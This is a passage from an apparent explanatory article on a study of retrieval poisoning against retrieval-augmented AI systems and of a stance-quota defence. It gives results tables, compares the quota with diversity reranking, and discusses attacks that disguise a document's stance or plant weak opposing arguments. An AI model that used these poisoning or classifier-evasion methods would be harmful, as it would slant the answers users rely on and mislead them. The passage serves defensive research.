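The retriever returns 50 documents ranked by relevance, and the classifier labels the first 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral. From these, the system takes the top two supporting documents, the top two opposing ones and the top neutral one. If a category falls short, the system searches ranks 21 to 50 for more of that kind. If it still has fewer than five documents, it fills the remaining places by rank, regardless of stance.

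For example, when the corpus contained poisoned supporting documents, the first 20 results for the question about selling birth control over the counter included 11 supporting documents, 9 opposing and none that the classifier labelled neutral. The system took two from each side and searched down to rank 50 for a neutral one. It found none, so it filled the fifth place with the next document by rank, which was supporting. The generator therefore received three supporting documents and two opposing ones. The single poisoned document was no longer among them, but the answer was still in favour.

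The quota went unfilled in only 10 of 420 cases (210 questions in each direction of poisoning), always for lack of a neutral document. All ten cases came from two topics, birth control and standardised testing. Giving the model only four documents in these cases would have kept the sides equal.

The added instruction warns the generator that the documents may be unbalanced and asks it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. The table gives the stance scores for Claude Opus 4.8 at the highest poisoning share, 18.9%. The last column is the difference between the two scores, which doesn't depend on the model's general leaning.

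| Defence | Target "supporting" | Target "opposing" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | -0.325 | 0.698 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | -0.291 | 0.547 |
| Quota only | +0.153 | +0.038 | 0.115 |
| Quota and instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 | 0.005 |

The quota alone removed 84% of the gap, and the instruction alone removed 22%. An instruction can make the generator more cautious about one-sided documents, but it can't add the missing arguments. The two defences together removed nearly all of the gap. The true remaining gap may be somewhat larger than measured, because the interval around each score extends 0.07 to 0.09 on either side.

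Yang and colleagues measure success by how close a score is to zero, but the unpoisoned system scored +0.043. The protected system's scores under attack, +0.024 and +0.019, are close to the +0.033 it scored on the unpoisoned corpus.

The defence moved the scores toward zero at all four levels of poisoning. After a correction for running eight tests, the improvement was statistically significant at every level except the lowest, where there was less skew to remove.

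With the four other generators, the defence cut the gap from 0.41–0.81 to 0.02–0.10. When the target was "supporting", answers still leaned slightly that way, with scores of +0.045 to +0.063. The researchers leave the cause open. The lean may exist even without poisoning, since Claude's unpoisoned score was almost as high, but they didn't run these four models without poisoning.

Individual answers also seem to have become more neutral. For Kimi-K2.6, the interval around the score shrank from about ±0.1 to ±0.05 or less. An even mix of supporting and opposing answers from the protected system would also have averaged near zero, but the interval would probably have stayed wide. Someone who asks a single question is therefore likely to get a balanced answer.

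### Diversity reranking

Some search systems already choose results that differ from one another, which might seem to produce balance without a stance classifier. Yang and colleagues tested a standard method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It picks documents one at a time, each time taking the document d with the highest value of

λ · Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max Sim(d, d′)

Sim is similarity, q is the question, and the maximum is over the documents d′ already chosen. With λ at 0.5, as in the experiment, a document with a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.7 to a chosen document scores 0.05. A document with similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.15, so it is chosen instead, even though it is less relevant to the question.

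The next table compares ways of choosing five documents at the 18.9% share, all without the added instruction. Random selection draws from the top 20. In each cell, the first number is for the target "supporting" and the second is for "opposing".

| Selection | Poisoned documents among the five | Stance score |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 1.74 / 1.42 | +0.373 / -0.325 |
| Random five | 1.27 / 1.15 | +0.330 / -0.234 |
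| MMR | 1.05 / 0.90 | +0.197 / -0.148 |
| Quota | 1.18 / 0.99 | +0.153 / +0.038 |

MMR let through fewer poisoned documents than the quota did, but it left more skew when the target was "opposing". MMR can replace a poisoned document with a sincere one that takes the same side but makes a different point. Suppose MMR selects one poisoned opposing document, two sincere opposing ones, one supporting and one neutral, for an average stance of -0.4. If the quota selects two poisoned opposing documents, two supporting ones and one neutral, the average is zero, even with twice as many poisoned documents.

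When the target was "supporting", the difference between MMR and the quota was too small to distinguish from chance. MMR still halved the gap between the two directions, to 0.345, so an operator who already uses it gets some protection.

### Accuracy, cost and ordinary answers

Yang and colleagues trained the classifier, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on 1,898 documents and tested it only on topics it hadn't seen. Its F1 score, which combines how many documents of a category it finds with how often its labels for that category are right, was 0.97 for neutral documents and about 0.85 for supporting and opposing ones. Its 90.5% accuracy on the injected documents may not carry over to news articles and forum posts, because most of its training documents came from ProCon and the injected ones were reworded passages from the same site.

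Even at this accuracy, 30% of the questions with supporting poison and 23% of those with opposing poison had at least one wrongly labelled document among the five selected. The full defence showed no clear extra skew on these questions, though the groups were small.

The defence adds little running time because it needs no extra calls to a large language model. Labelling 20 documents took 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, 1.5% of the median time Claude took to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took almost a second, or 16%. Labelling all 50 took nearly four seconds on the ordinary processor, but the system does this only when a category has too few documents.

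Yang and colleagues also compared answers with and without the defence on an unpoisoned corpus. GPT-5.4 rated them on a five-point scale without knowing which system had produced them. With the defence, scores for coverage of the arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51 and for relevance from 4.72 to 4.88, while those for source support and accuracy barely changed. Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also gave the defended system higher averages on all four measures, though they agreed on the better answer in only 60% of pairs.

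The undefended answers came from the same poorly documented run as the baseline stance score, which weakens the comparison. The comparison also covers only contested questions, so it doesn't show how the quota would affect answers to questions with a correct answer.

### An attacker who knows the rule

Yang and colleagues do not report testing the defence against an attacker who had adapted to it. Their poisoned documents argued openly for one side, which is the easiest case for a stance classifier.

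An attacker could try to disguise a document's stance. In the earlier voting-machine example, the classifier mislabelled two poisoned supporting documents as opposing even though the attacker had not disguised them. They took the two places meant for opposing documents, so the generator read four supporting documents and no opposing ones. The defence had raised the number of poisoned documents it read from three to four.

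Researchers are also studying how to disguise a text's stance deliberately. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) presents a method that rewrites social media posts to change a stance classifier's label while preserving their meaning. The aim is to reach people whose feeds show them only their own side's views. Nobody appears to have tried the method on the classifier in this defence, which reads longer texts.

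Weak arguments for the other side would be harder to catch, because their labels would be correct. The quota counts documents regardless of quality, and the highest-ranked opposing documents fill the opposing places. If these are weak, the generator receives a balanced number of documents but poorer arguments for one side. The added instruction is to use the strongest evidence on each side, but the generator can only choose from the documents it receives.

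The strongest reply to these objections is that a quota, unlike GRADA or RAGSentinel, doesn't need to separate poisoned documents from honest ones. If a planted article and a health charity's article take the same side, both count towards the limit on that side's places. A quota therefore works against a campaign that uses only true claims, and the operator doesn't have to decide whether the campaign is an attack or ordinary advocacy.

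But the attacker still influences the case for one side. When the poisoned documents were supporting ones, they made up an average of 1.18 of the five documents. The quota normally reserves two places for supporting documents, so the attacker probably wrote about half of the supporting case that the generator read.

### When equal numbers mislead

The quota can overrepresent the minority view when the evidence strongly favours one answer. If 18 of the first 20 documents support a claim and two oppose it, the quota gives each side two places, so the opposing documents go from a tenth of the first 20 to two fifths of what the generator reads. If asked whether vaccines cause autism, the system would search as far as rank 50 for documents saying that they do. The added instruction calls for balance only if the question is "genuinely contested", but by then the generator is reading equal numbers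 of documents from each side.

The quota also helps fringe campaigns. Two of a campaign's documents anywhere in the top 50 may be enough if few others support the same position, whereas without the quota they would have to reach the top five.

A proportional quota would avoid false balance by matching each side's share to the evidence. But if the operator measured that share by counting documents in the corpus, an attacker could change it by adding documents. The fixed quota resists poisoning because it ignores how many documents each side has, which is also why it misrepresents lopsided evidence. The operator could take the proportions from outside sources, such as scientific reviews, but would then have to decide which sources to trust.

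Someone must therefore decide which questions should get a quota. AI companies already make a similar distinction in their rules for political answers. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), one-sided coverage counts as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for one side. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asks the model to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

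These standards are sensible, but they don't resolve the hard cases, because people who disagree about a question often also disagree about whether it is legitimately contested. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their topics from an existing list of controversies. A live service would need to sort every incoming question. It would create false balance if it classed a settled question as contested, and it would leave a contested question unprotected by classing it as settled.

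### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Developers have published detailed tests of political bias, but none of the tests from 2025 and 2026 described here includes poisoned retrieval.

OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions in October 2025, covering 100 topics with five political slants each. A model graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and opinions presented as the model's own. The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in normal use showed signs of political bias.

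However, OpenAI excluded behaviour tied to web search because separate systems choose the sources. Web search is the part of the service that poisoned documents would affect, and OpenAI relies on it for election information, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. The 0.01% figure wouldn't be reassuring even if it covered search, because an attack on a single topic could slant every answer on that topic while barely changing the overall rate.

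Anthropic published a different test in November 2025. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair taking opposing views on the same political subject, and checked whether the two responses were equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The method description mentions no retrieved documents, and each test was a single exchange. A Claude model did the main grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check using GPT-5, whose grades differed most from Claude's on Llama 4.

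In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% for even-handedness. Anthropic also tested how often the models searched the web when given more than 600 prompts about the US midterm elections. They searched 92% and 95% of the time. The test didn't measure the stance of the pages they found or of the answers based on those pages.

A high even-handedness score may be a poor guide to how a model responds to slanted sources. In the Yang experiment, answers from Claude Opus 4.8, the next version after the one that scored 95%, moved by about a third of a step. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues told the model to use only the retrieved documents, while Anthropic's tests measure how it treats opposing requests. A developer could combine the two methods by adding documents in known proportions to Anthropic's existing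 prompts, such as five supporting, then three supporting and two opposing, and measuring how far the answers move.
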